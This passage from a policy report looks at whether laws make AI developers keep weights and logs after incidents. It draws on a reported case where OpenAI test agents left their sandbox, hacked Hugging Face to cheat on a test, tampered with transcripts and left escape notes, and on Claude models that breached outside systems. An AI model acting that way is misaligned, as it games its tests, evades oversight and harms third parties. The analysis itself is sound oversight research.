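| Trigger for a report | Tampering, theft or loss of control that causes injury; catastrophic harm; some deception by the model | Listed behaviours, breaches and capabilities, including lucky near misses | Any unauthorised access to weights, or change or theft; loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by the model |
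| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing serious risks | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police if life is at risk |
| What the developer must keep | Text redacted from published documents | Nothing specified | Redacted text; audit reports; assessment reports and supporting material |
| For how long | 5 years | Not applicable | Audit reports: deployment plus 5 years. The rest: 5 years |
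| Who may inspect | No special inspection power | Commerce Department, to check compliance | Auditors and assessors; federal officials may see their reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2 million per violation, each day separate | $1 million per violation, each day separate |

### Inspecting records that no longer exist

Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department demand records from a developer, take sworn testimony, issue subpoenas and order a company to hand over records it had left out. These powers are meant to check whether companies obey the reporting rule, not to find out who sabotaged a model, though an official would often need the same files for both.

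In the coding case, the report under Moran's bill is due on day 7, when the weights are already gone and about 26 days of the faulty model's logs remain. If the department takes four weeks to read the report and send a demand, the demand arrives on day 35, after the last of those logs expired around day 33, and the developer can comply fully without handing over anything useful.

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the report would be due at about the time the retrained model was deployed. If the developer was large enough, the Under Secretary could then order a special assessment, and the assessor could request any material reasonably necessary. The assessor would receive the repaired model but only a description of the old one, and would have to rely on the company's account of how similar the two are.

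The penalties also give a company that fears what an investigation might find an incentive to report on time, say little, and clean up quickly. Failing to report could cost millions of dollars, while neither bill has a specific fine for destroying the weights in a repair.

A good reply is that other law already fills the gap. A company that has just told the federal government about a suspected intrusion can hardly claim it didn't expect an investigation. Under the reasoning in Kernell's case, an employee who then deletes files to obstruct that investigation commits a crime. With a reporting duty, the warning also comes earlier. In the coding case, the first outside letter arrives on day 20, but a report on day 3 or day 7 would put the company's knowledge in writing about two weeks sooner.

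The reply is right about deliberate destruction, but honest engineers would destroy most of the evidence in this example, and the obstruction statute doesn't punish them for it. Moran's protections for reports also weaken the argument about expecting litigation. A company could say it had no reason to expect an enforcement case because the law it reported under forbids officials to bring one using the report.

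Congress's cyber-incident reporting law for critical infrastructure requires companies to preserve relevant data as well as report incidents, but the AI bills contain no such preservation duty. Their drafters seem more likely to have not thought of a repair as a loss of evidence than to have considered a preservation duty and rejected it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the bill.

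### Auditors who may not take notes

The July FRONTIER text would give auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for their work. To protect trade secrets, security and public safety, however, a large developer could forbid them to copy, keep or remove material, and could even restrict note-taking. These limits would make it difficult for an outside auditor to hold a copy of the evidence, which would be a useful backup if the developer lost its own.

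Developers have a reasonable case for such limits, because the weights of a leading model are worth stealing and an auditing firm may guard them less well than the developer does. But the restriction covers far more than weights. Under the July text, a developer could stop an auditor from recording a hash of the weights, though the hash would reveal no secrets.

The licensed assessors who would examine the largest companies get better terms. A company's security rules for them must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential information, and the assessor must describe any important limit on access in its report. Assessors must also keep their own supporting material for five years, so a company that banned all copying would put its assessor in breach of the law.

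The bill's supporters have mostly discussed who should check the companies. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Obernolte said the bill would require independent evaluation and timely incident reports without undermining American innovation.

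Anthropic has also proposed outside evaluators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting. Under a confidential draft the company has shown lawmakers, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger, again on the scale of 50 people or $1 billion, would have 72 hours to report it. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that Congress should act on.

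Hashim (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, arguing that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

These arguments don't address what an evaluator would find after an incident. Even a wholly independent evaluator can arrive to find that the developer has replaced the model it came to examine. This problem is becoming pressing even without a new law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

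### The December bills

By early December, Congress had three proposals that were more ambitious. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has revised that bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

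Hashim and colleagues describe a common design, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have advanced models evaluated and could block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public use. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Their comparison does not mention a duty to keep evidence after an incident. The bills may still contain one, since a short summary could easily leave it out, but no one is promoting it as a benefit of the bills.

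Each design could help an investigator indirectly. A government evaluator who tested the coding model before launch could compare the results with its later behaviour, and one who worked in the building might hear about a hurried repair before it was finished. If MONITOR's approval rule applied to retrained versions, the developer would need approval before putting the repaired model into service, and the regulator could then demand a copy of the old one. But waiting for approval would leave the client exposed for longer, so a sensible rule would let the repair go ahead at once and require a copy of the old model.

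Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company facing that liability should anticipate lawsuits earlier, so its ordinary civil duty to preserve evidence would begin earlier. It would also have more reason to hope that the evidence disappears. Without a clear preservation duty, it's hard to guess which effect would be stronger.

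The SAFE AI sponsors have promised incident reporting, outside checks and civil penalties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that "the companies write their own rules" while their models hack other companies' systems. Her objection applies equally to a company that decides for itself which files to save after a sabotage. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments from experts, so they could still add a preservation clause.

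None of these bills has much chance of passing soon in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Hashim and colleagues add that most of SAFE AI's measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

### What states could still add

A state might act sooner, if Congress allows it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three existing state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had yet proposed, but thought it was harmful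 on balance because it would override so much state law.

The July FRONTIER text kept a version of this clause that would bar states from placing new obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. A state law requiring a developer to keep a snapshot on its own premises doesn't obviously fall under any of the three, because the developer wouldn't have to disclose or report anything. A law requiring it to give the snapshot to a state auditor almost certainly would. Courts could still punish spoliation, since the clause exempts general laws that don't single out AI developers.

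Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. California already requires the largest developers to publish how they will respond to a critical safety incident. The state could require them to begin that response by copying the weights and pausing log deletion, but under its current definition of a critical safety incident, the rule would not apply to the coding model until someone was hurt.

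## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI, Hugging Face, 15 states and members of Congress soon had an interest in the same evidence.

The intrusion came from the models' own behavior, and nobody is known to have tampered with them. It was an attempt to cheat on the test, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. Investigators therefore had no saboteur to identify, and no suspect inside the company was deciding which files to keep. The case otherwise resembles a suspected compromise, because several companies held parts of the evidence, engineers had to clean up quickly, and outsiders depended on the developer to explain what its models had done.

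### Who noticed and who held the logs

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later, the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had told law enforcement and rebuilt the compromised machines, but did not know which model was responsible. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, it first tried commercial AI models. Their safety filters blocked the attack code in the logs, so it ran a model with public weights on its own computers.

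Some of these logs came from the machine the agents had worked from, which another firm's customer was renting. Hugging Face retrieved part of the agents' logs from it while fighting off the intrusion. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it matched these logs with its own records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Its own records alone would have shown only the activity that reached its systems.

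OpenAI discovered its role a week after the attack ended. Its technical report describes two earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal server, so they took it offline and preserved its storage. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

A third alert, on 19 July, concerned a separate break-in on OpenAI's own systems. It led staff to an outside account where the agents had stored files, including Hugging Face passwords and keys. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these after the attack, and that the same account had appeared in its own investigation. The match was possible because OpenAI had preserved the files before removing them from public view.

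OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models as the attackers on 21 July. Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added a short update the next day. As a result, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) could give exact dates for the attack, but not for OpenAI's discovery of it. OpenAI published a full chronology on 26 August.

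| Evidence | Who held it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' logs on the rented machine | Another firm's customer | Hugging Face retrieved part of them |
| Records of activity on the victim's systems | Hugging Face | It used them to check the agents' logs |
| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | It showed about 1,300 to outside investigators |
| Messages between agents | OpenAI | It copied them on 20 July |
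| Files in the outside account | The account's provider | OpenAI preserved them, then removed them from public view |
| Compromised machines | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Both companies wiped or rebuilt them |
| Weights of the main model | OpenAI | It encrypted them and restricted access |

The record is weakest on the compromised machines themselves. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised, then began rebuilding the surrounding cluster, database and storage. It doesn't say whether it copied the machines before wiping them, a step the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. Its plan for future incidents covers alerts, escalation and the authority to stop a test, but includes no step for preserving evidence.

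OpenAI took more care with the weights, apparently because it considered the model dangerous. By 23 July it had locked down the family of research models involved, although on 29 July it found another checkpoint still running. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. These steps were meant to contain the model, but they also preserved the weights.

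### Why state law may not have required a report

OpenAI may have had no duty to tell any state about the intrusion. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers. Of the four kinds of incident these laws cover, three require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions.

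The first is that the model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because the agents had bypassed restrictions to get answers they were not supposed to have. But one could also say that the agents had used every available means to finish the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. Deception became easier to argue after the later discovery that agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to fool people.

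The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. This condition is probably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and did not expect an attack on a real company.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because the incident must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Financial losses were limited, and Arnold and Llerena considered the intrusion far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar damage the laws describe. A regulator could reply that OpenAI itself called the incident unprecedented and described the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". That argument is reasonable, but a company deciding whether to report could easily reject it.

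Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a regulator often can't tell whether these conditions are met without the information a report is supposed to provide. They add that a report would have contained little anyway, and recommend broader reporting duties and powers to investigate. If a full report would interfere with the repair, they would accept a brief notice first and the details later. This would help a busy response team, but the later report would be useful only if the evidence survived until someone wrote it, and they do not propose a duty to preserve the evidence.

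### The attorneys general's letter

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking the company to preserve "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information". They said OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They also asked it to stop tests of this kind until it could show it could run them safely.

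They listed eleven categories of material. The first four cover the intrusion, OpenAI's discovery of it, the "pre-release model" involved, and the company's internal reviews and public statements. The next three cover other cases in which models used exposed passwords, other tests of advanced hacking, and earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models. The eighth covers notes that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping the company's controls. The last three cover safety policies for testing, employees' concerns or recommendations about safeguards, and the staff involved.

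The list does not mention weights or checkpoints, but the third category, "All materials relating in any way to the 'pre-release model'", is better read as including them. The attorneys general asked for "data" as well as documents, and weights are data. It would also be strange to preserve every email about the model but delete the model itself, when its behaviour is the subject of the inquiry. OpenAI could argue that the category covers only documents about the model, because lawyers who wanted trillions of weights preserved would have said so. Even so, any careful lawyer would tell OpenAI to follow the broader reading.

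Even on the broader reading, the third category leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI had already released. The first category, on the intrusion, should cover the version of Sol used in the test. Whether it covers earlier checkpoints is less clear. An investigator would want to examine them to find out when the model learned to break out of test environments, but a company could argue that a checkpoint from months before the intrusion has little to do with it. The attorneys general could have avoided this argument with a sentence naming the weights, checkpoints and training records of every model involved.

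Unlike a subpoena or court order, the letter is not binding, and OpenAI could not be fined merely for ignoring it. The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the materials "could result in spoliation sanctions if litigation were to ensue", so any sanctions would have to wait for a lawsuit. State attorneys general can usually demand documents under their consumer-protection laws before they sue, but this letter made no such demand.

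The letter's main legal effect is to establish what OpenAI knew. After 3 August, the company could hardly claim that it did not anticipate litigation. It would have had difficulty claiming this even on 20 July, when it linked its models to an intrusion that the victim had already reported to law enforcement. The earlier date matters because OpenAI's responders began cleaning up around then. If the duty to preserve evidence began only with the letter, it did not cover anything they wiped in the preceding two weeks.

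### Requests from Congress

Members of Congress mostly asked for explanations. In a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) on 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing but did not ask for logs or ask OpenAI to preserve anything.

On 10 August, 29 House members went further, asking OpenAI to publish the logs by 24 August and answer 23 numbered questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They wanted the instructions and scoring incentives that OpenAI had given the models, and the models' written reasoning or a detailed description of it. They did not ask OpenAI to preserve the weights or the original logs.

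OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. According to Casar (2026), the company referred the members to its conference talk, its blog post, the outside investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the maker of the software the agents had exploited. On 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient, complained that OpenAI had still not released the logs, and set a new deadline of 15 September. He also asked again what had happened to the passwords and data the models took, including what OpenAI had retained.

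Casar had a good point when he described the investigation as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators". But the complete logs contained working attack methods and probably other people's passwords, so publishing them would have been risky, and OpenAI had good reason to withhold at least part of them. A confidential inspection would have been a better way to settle the dispute, but individual members of Congress can't order one; that would take a committee with subpoena power.

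### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of those six days on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They had unusually good access to evidence for outsiders, and eventually read, mostly with AI help, about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. From these they concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

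To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they judged that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. Many transcripts had small gaps, partly because resets of the agents' temporary machines had erased recent history. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored them. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

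The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had cut off access to it after the incident. The investigators could therefore study what the model had done, but could not test whether it would do the same under different circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning.

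The investigators had so much text to read that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They found that it sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Someone investigating a sabotaged model would have even more reason to use a model from another developer.

For a sabotage case, the investigation's most important limit was that OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude how the behaviour arose in training. The investigation was therefore not designed to find out whether somebody had planted a tendency to break out of test environments. OpenAI examined its own training records and found that unauthorised probing of its systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. This is plausible evidence of an ordinary training fault, but checking OpenAI's account was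 also outside the investigation's scope.

Shortly before this investigation began, METR described what a full inquiry would need. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain the model without parts of the data to see which parts caused the behaviour. Everything except the interviews depends on the developer having kept the weights, logs or training data.

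### Anthropic's older records

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for signs that its models had also reached the internet during hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the time of the report had not noticed anything, and might never have found out without the transcripts.

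In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. The transcript was by then more than six months old, so Anthropic would already have lost it if it deleted transcripts after 30 days, or even after the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

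Anthropic had also kept the models and could restart them from chosen points in the old transcripts. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. The researchers edited the transcript to add stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the hints more often but mostly carried on. When they added a line saying outright that it had reached a live public system, in every rerun it abandoned its original method of uploading the software. The experiment required both the transcript and the model's weights.

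The results led Anthropic to change its account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. If Anthropic had deleted its records after the July announcement, it would have been left with the earlier, more flattering explanation.

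Anthropic was still investigating itself, and even with its training records it could not identify a single root cause. But it published the transcript of the worst case and signed an agreement giving METR an initial eight weeks for its review, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In July it had said that METR would also be able to run the relevant models. These steps were much closer to what a sabotage investigation would require, although they were still voluntary.

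### Preserved but not disclosed

OpenAI appears to have preserved most of the evidence that people later asked for. It withheld the main model from the investigators and the full logs from Congress, but neither decision destroyed any evidence. A court or a committee with subpoena power can still order the company to produce what it has kept, but no order can recover data from a wiped machine.

OpenAI saved a server's storage on 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face and without any request from outside, which weakens the claim that developers will destroy evidence unless a specific law stops them. By late July, however, it also had lawyers, outside security experts and worldwide attention. A little-noticed fault affecting one client's software would bring much less pressure, and an executive who had ordered the fault as sabotage would have a reason to resist that pressure.

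Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's account of what it preserved. If the company had given an outside party a hash of the weights on 23 July, anyone who later got access to the files could check that they were the ones it preserved that week.

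## Preservation rules in aviation, defence contracting and critical infrastructure

OpenAI could largely decide what to keep after its agents broke into Hugging Face. American airlines must preserve evidence after a crash, and many defence contractors must do so after a break-in to their computers. The US government has drafted but not yet issued a rule that would put a similar duty on companies in sectors such as energy, banking, health care and information technology. The event triggers all three duties, whether or not anyone plans to sue.

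| | Aviation | Defence contracting | Critical infrastructure (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 49 CFR 830.10 | DFARS 252.204-7012 | CIRCIA rule, section 226.13 |
| Trigger | An accident or a listed serious incident | Discovery of a cyber incident that affects certain defence information or support | Reasonable belief that a substantial cyber incident occurred, or a ransom payment |
| What to keep | Wreckage, cargo, mail, recordings and records | Images of affected systems and relevant monitoring data | Ten kinds of incident data |
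| How long | Until investigators take it or release it | At least 90 days after the report | At least two years after the latest required report |
| Limits on repair | Nobody may move wreckage except for safety or to protect it | None stated | None stated, if the original data survive |
| Who holds it | The operator, then the investigators | The contractor, unless the Pentagon asks for it | The company |

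### Aircraft wreckage

The aviation rule, part of the eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, applies to the aircraft's operator, usually the airline. The operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, of any accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. It must also report certain incidents without injuries, such as a fire in flight, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, or an airliner landing on the wrong runway. The crew can observe all of these events, so the operator's duty begins before anyone knows the cause.

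The operator must then preserve, "to the extent possible", the wreckage and all records of the aircraft's operation and maintenance, including flight and voice recordings. Until the investigators take over, people may move wreckage without permission, but only to free someone injured or trapped, protect the wreckage from further damage, or protect the public from injury. If possible, they must sketch, describe and photograph its original position. The operator must also keep its internal reports and memoranda about the event until the NTSB says otherwise.

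The investigation of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 depended heavily on wreckage. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. A teacher found the panel in a back garden, and the NTSB worked out from marks on the panel and its frame that four bolts had been missing before it came loose. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the accident. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's rule on preserving evidence expressly lets people disconnect a recorder at the scene. In 2024 the US Congress ordered a move to recorders that keep 25 hours.

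Boeing's records were incomplete too, as the company could find no record of its workers opening the panel at the factory the previous September. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators in March 2024 that investigators still didn't know who had done the work, and that the factory's security footage had been overwritten. Boeing said it kept such footage for 30 days. The preservation duty began with the accident, more than two months after the footage would have been overwritten, and it applied only to the airline, not the manufacturer.

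The developer of the coding model also keeps its logs for 30 days and, like Boeing, holds the evidence of how the fault got in. An AI rule that copied the aviation wording would bind the company operating the model but could fail to cover the company that trained it.

### Defence contractors' computers

The Pentagon's contracting rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), include a clause titled *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). The clause applies when a contractor discovers a cyber incident affecting "covered defense information" or the computers that handle it. Covered defense information is sensitive but unclassified material, such as engineering drawings or source code with a military use. The clause also applies when an incident affects a contractor's ability to provide support that the government has designated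 as critical to military operations.

The contractor must report the incident within 72 hours. It must keep "images of all known affected information systems" and relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after the report, so that the Pentagon has time to request them or decline. These duties apply even if the contractor is not certain that anyone changed or stole anything, because the clause defines a compromise to include a breach of security policy in which unauthorised disclosure, modification or loss of data "may have occurred".

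An image is a complete copy of a computer's storage. Once the contractor has made one, it can wipe and rebuild the machine without losing what was stored there, so the clause doesn't need to restrict repairs. The main weakness is the word "known", which means the contractor has no duty to image a compromised machine it overlooks. It must, however, search its network for compromised machines and accounts.

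Ninety days would be long enough in the coding case. If the developer were subject to the clause and reported on day 3, it would have to keep the images until day 93, well after the client's letter on day 20 and the regulator's on day 45. An image of a server that ran the model would normally include the weights, the configuration and any logs stored on that machine, although the clause doesn't mention them.

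Some evidence may be dangerous to handle. A contractor that isolates malicious software must submit it to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center as instructed, and must not send it to the official who manages the contract.

The clause also requires a contractor that stores covered information with an outside cloud provider to make sure that the provider follows the same rules on reporting and preservation. In March 2025 the defence contractor MorseCorp agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle federal claims about its cybersecurity. The Justice Department said that, among other failings, the company had for years used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met these requirements, including the one on preserving media. The case suggests that the government will act before any evidence is lost, though it doesn't show how often the images help to catch an intruder.

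The clause remains in force. A July memo from the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), suspended the next phase of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme but kept the clause as the baseline. Other federal contractors may soon have similar reporting duties. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* that coming rules will give them 72 hours to report breaches involving sensitive unclassified information.

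### The unfinished rule for critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way*, CISA expects the rule to cover more than 300,000 organisations in 16 sectors.

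CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and sent a final version of its incident reporting rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still awaiting approval on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The review can take up to 90 days, or until the end of December. The final text was not public when the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October, so CISA may have changed the preservation terms. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

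CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) would require a company to start preserving data once it reasonably believed that a substantial cyber incident had occurred or once it paid a ransom, whichever came first. The company would have 72 hours from forming that belief to report the incident. It would have to keep the data for two years after its latest required report, so each required update would restart the two-year period.

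| Data the draft rule covers | Nearest equivalent in the coding case |
|---|---|
| Communications with the attacker | Any message from whoever planted the fault |
| Signs of compromise, such as unusual logins and samples of malicious software | Unusual access to training files; possibly the faulty weights |
| Relevant log entries | The client's inference logs and the staff access logs |
| Forensic material, such as memory captures, disk images and affected machines | A snapshot, and the servers that ran the model |
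| Network data | Traffic to and from the storage that held the weights |
| Information on how the attacker got in | Upload records for the planted examples |
| Software versions and settings | The model version, system prompt and configuration |
| A description of any stolen data | A list of the files that left the company |
| Records of any ransom payment | Probably none |
| Forensic and other reports on the incident | The developer's own findings |

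A company would not have to create data it didn't already have, so the developer would not break the rule by having failed to record a log. But the faulty weights do exist on day 0. Overwriting the only copy would probably break the rule if the weights count as forensic material or malicious software, though the draft doesn't mention weights or models. The company would also have to keep data in its original format, so it couldn't save only a compressed version of the weights.

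When CISA asked for views before writing the draft, two trade groups, CTIA and the Information Technology Industry Council, said that preservation could be costly. CISA agreed and narrowed the list. A company would have to keep only the log entries, memory captures and images that it believed in good faith to be relevant, and a description of stolen files instead of copies. CISA thought that keeping data for two to three years would match existing practice, and chose two years to limit the cost.

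Clarke and colleagues found that harmless training examples can help a backdoor form, so relevance is harder to judge for training data than for evidence from an ordinary break-in. A developer that kept only the suspicious examples could in good faith discard part of the cause.

Businesses raised wider objections at public meetings in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports complaints that the rule could swamp CISA with trivial reports and duplicate other agencies' requirements. Some participants also warned that collecting details of many companies' systems and unfixed weaknesses in one place would be a security risk. These objections mostly concern reporting rather than preservation, since companies would keep the preserved data themselves unless the government lawfully demanded it.

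Both the draft and Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would keep a company's report out of court, but not the underlying records. Only the draft would require the company to preserve those records.

Enforcement looks weak. CISA could subpoena a company that failed to report, and could refer it to officials who can bar it from federal contracts, but the draft's enforcement provisions set no fine for destroying data. Federal agencies have also struggled to keep their own logs. The White House told them in 2021 to keep most logs for 30 months, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had not met the logging requirements.

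### Why the duty begins before a lawsuit

The agencies behind these rules want to learn quickly what went wrong so they can protect other people. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not determine liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The Pentagon needs to know what information an intruder saw, even if it does not intend to sue the contractor.

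CISA argues that an attack's method may not be obvious at first, and that poor preservation in the first days can make the method hard to determine later. One of its examples is SUNBURST, malicious code that attackers hid in updates to SolarWinds software. In attacks like this, investigators often don't learn the full extent of the attack or who carried it out until months after discovery. A customer with no plans to sue might hold the log that identifies the attacker, and ordinary spoliation law might leave the customer free to delete it.

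Under a rule like the Pentagon's, the developer of the coding model also couldn't avoid the duty by arguing that it expected no lawsuit. The duty would depend on what the developer had discovered about the model, regardless of what the client knew.

### How far a model resembles wreckage

Wreckage is unique, so the aviation rule has to stop people from touching it. A developer can make an exact copy of a model and check it with a hash, which makes the defence clause a better guide for AI. Engineers could take a snapshot and then repair the model without waiting for an investigator. The aviation rule is still useful in emergencies when even a quick copy would take too long. Responders could act first and record what they changed, much as rescuers photograph wreckage before moving it.

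Aviation regulators also require airliners to carry flight recorders, so investigators can usually expect some record of the flight to exist. A preservation duty can't provide that assurance. The US has no general equivalent for AI models, so capturing the early history of a slow attack would take a separate rule on how long developers must routinely keep logs.

Unlike wreckage, a preserved copy of a dangerous model could be stolen and run. How much risk this adds depends on what the retraining changed. The retrained coding model would probably have nearly all the abilities of the old one, and the developer has to guard it anyway, so keeping the old weights behind the same protections would add little risk. But if the developer retrained a model to remove knowledge of how to build weapons, the old weights could be much more dangerous than the new ones and would need stricter protection.

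The risk of theft grows with every extra copy of the weights, whether held by a regulator, an opposing lawyer or an auditor. It would usually be safer to leave the weights with the developer, let investigators examine them there, and deposit only the hash with an outside party. However, a suspect inside the company might still be able to delete the weights. CISA's draft would require reasonable safeguards against deletion but not an outside custodian, so an AI rule would need to go further, for instance by requiring storage that no single executive can erase.

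AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB. An airline's duty to keep wreckage ends when investigators take it or release it, and a defence contractor can rely on the Pentagon to ask for the images or decline them. A developer told to keep a model "until investigators release it" might have to keep it forever, because no agency has the job of releasing it and the regulator proposed in the December bills does not exist yet.

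Until such a body exists, a fixed period that a court or regulator could extend seems more practical. Two years looks safer than the Pentagon's 90 days, because nobody has the job of deciding within three months whether the evidence is worth collecting. Keeping the final weights of a one-trillion-parameter model in ready storage for two years would cost about $960 at the prices used earlier. A full set of checkpoints and logs would cost much more.

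### Whether the rules already bind AI developers

The aviation rule doesn't bind an AI developer merely because an airline uses its model. The airline would have to keep its own records of how it used the model to operate or maintain an aircraft, but it could not preserve weights that only the developer held.

The defence clause binds a developer only if a contract includes it. According to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, the Pentagon must put the clause in every contract except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. A standard chatbot subscription might therefore be exempt, but a model adapted for the military probably would not be. The Pentagon's $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025 was an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the ordinary procurement rules, so the clause would apply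 to that work only if the parties had agreed to include it.

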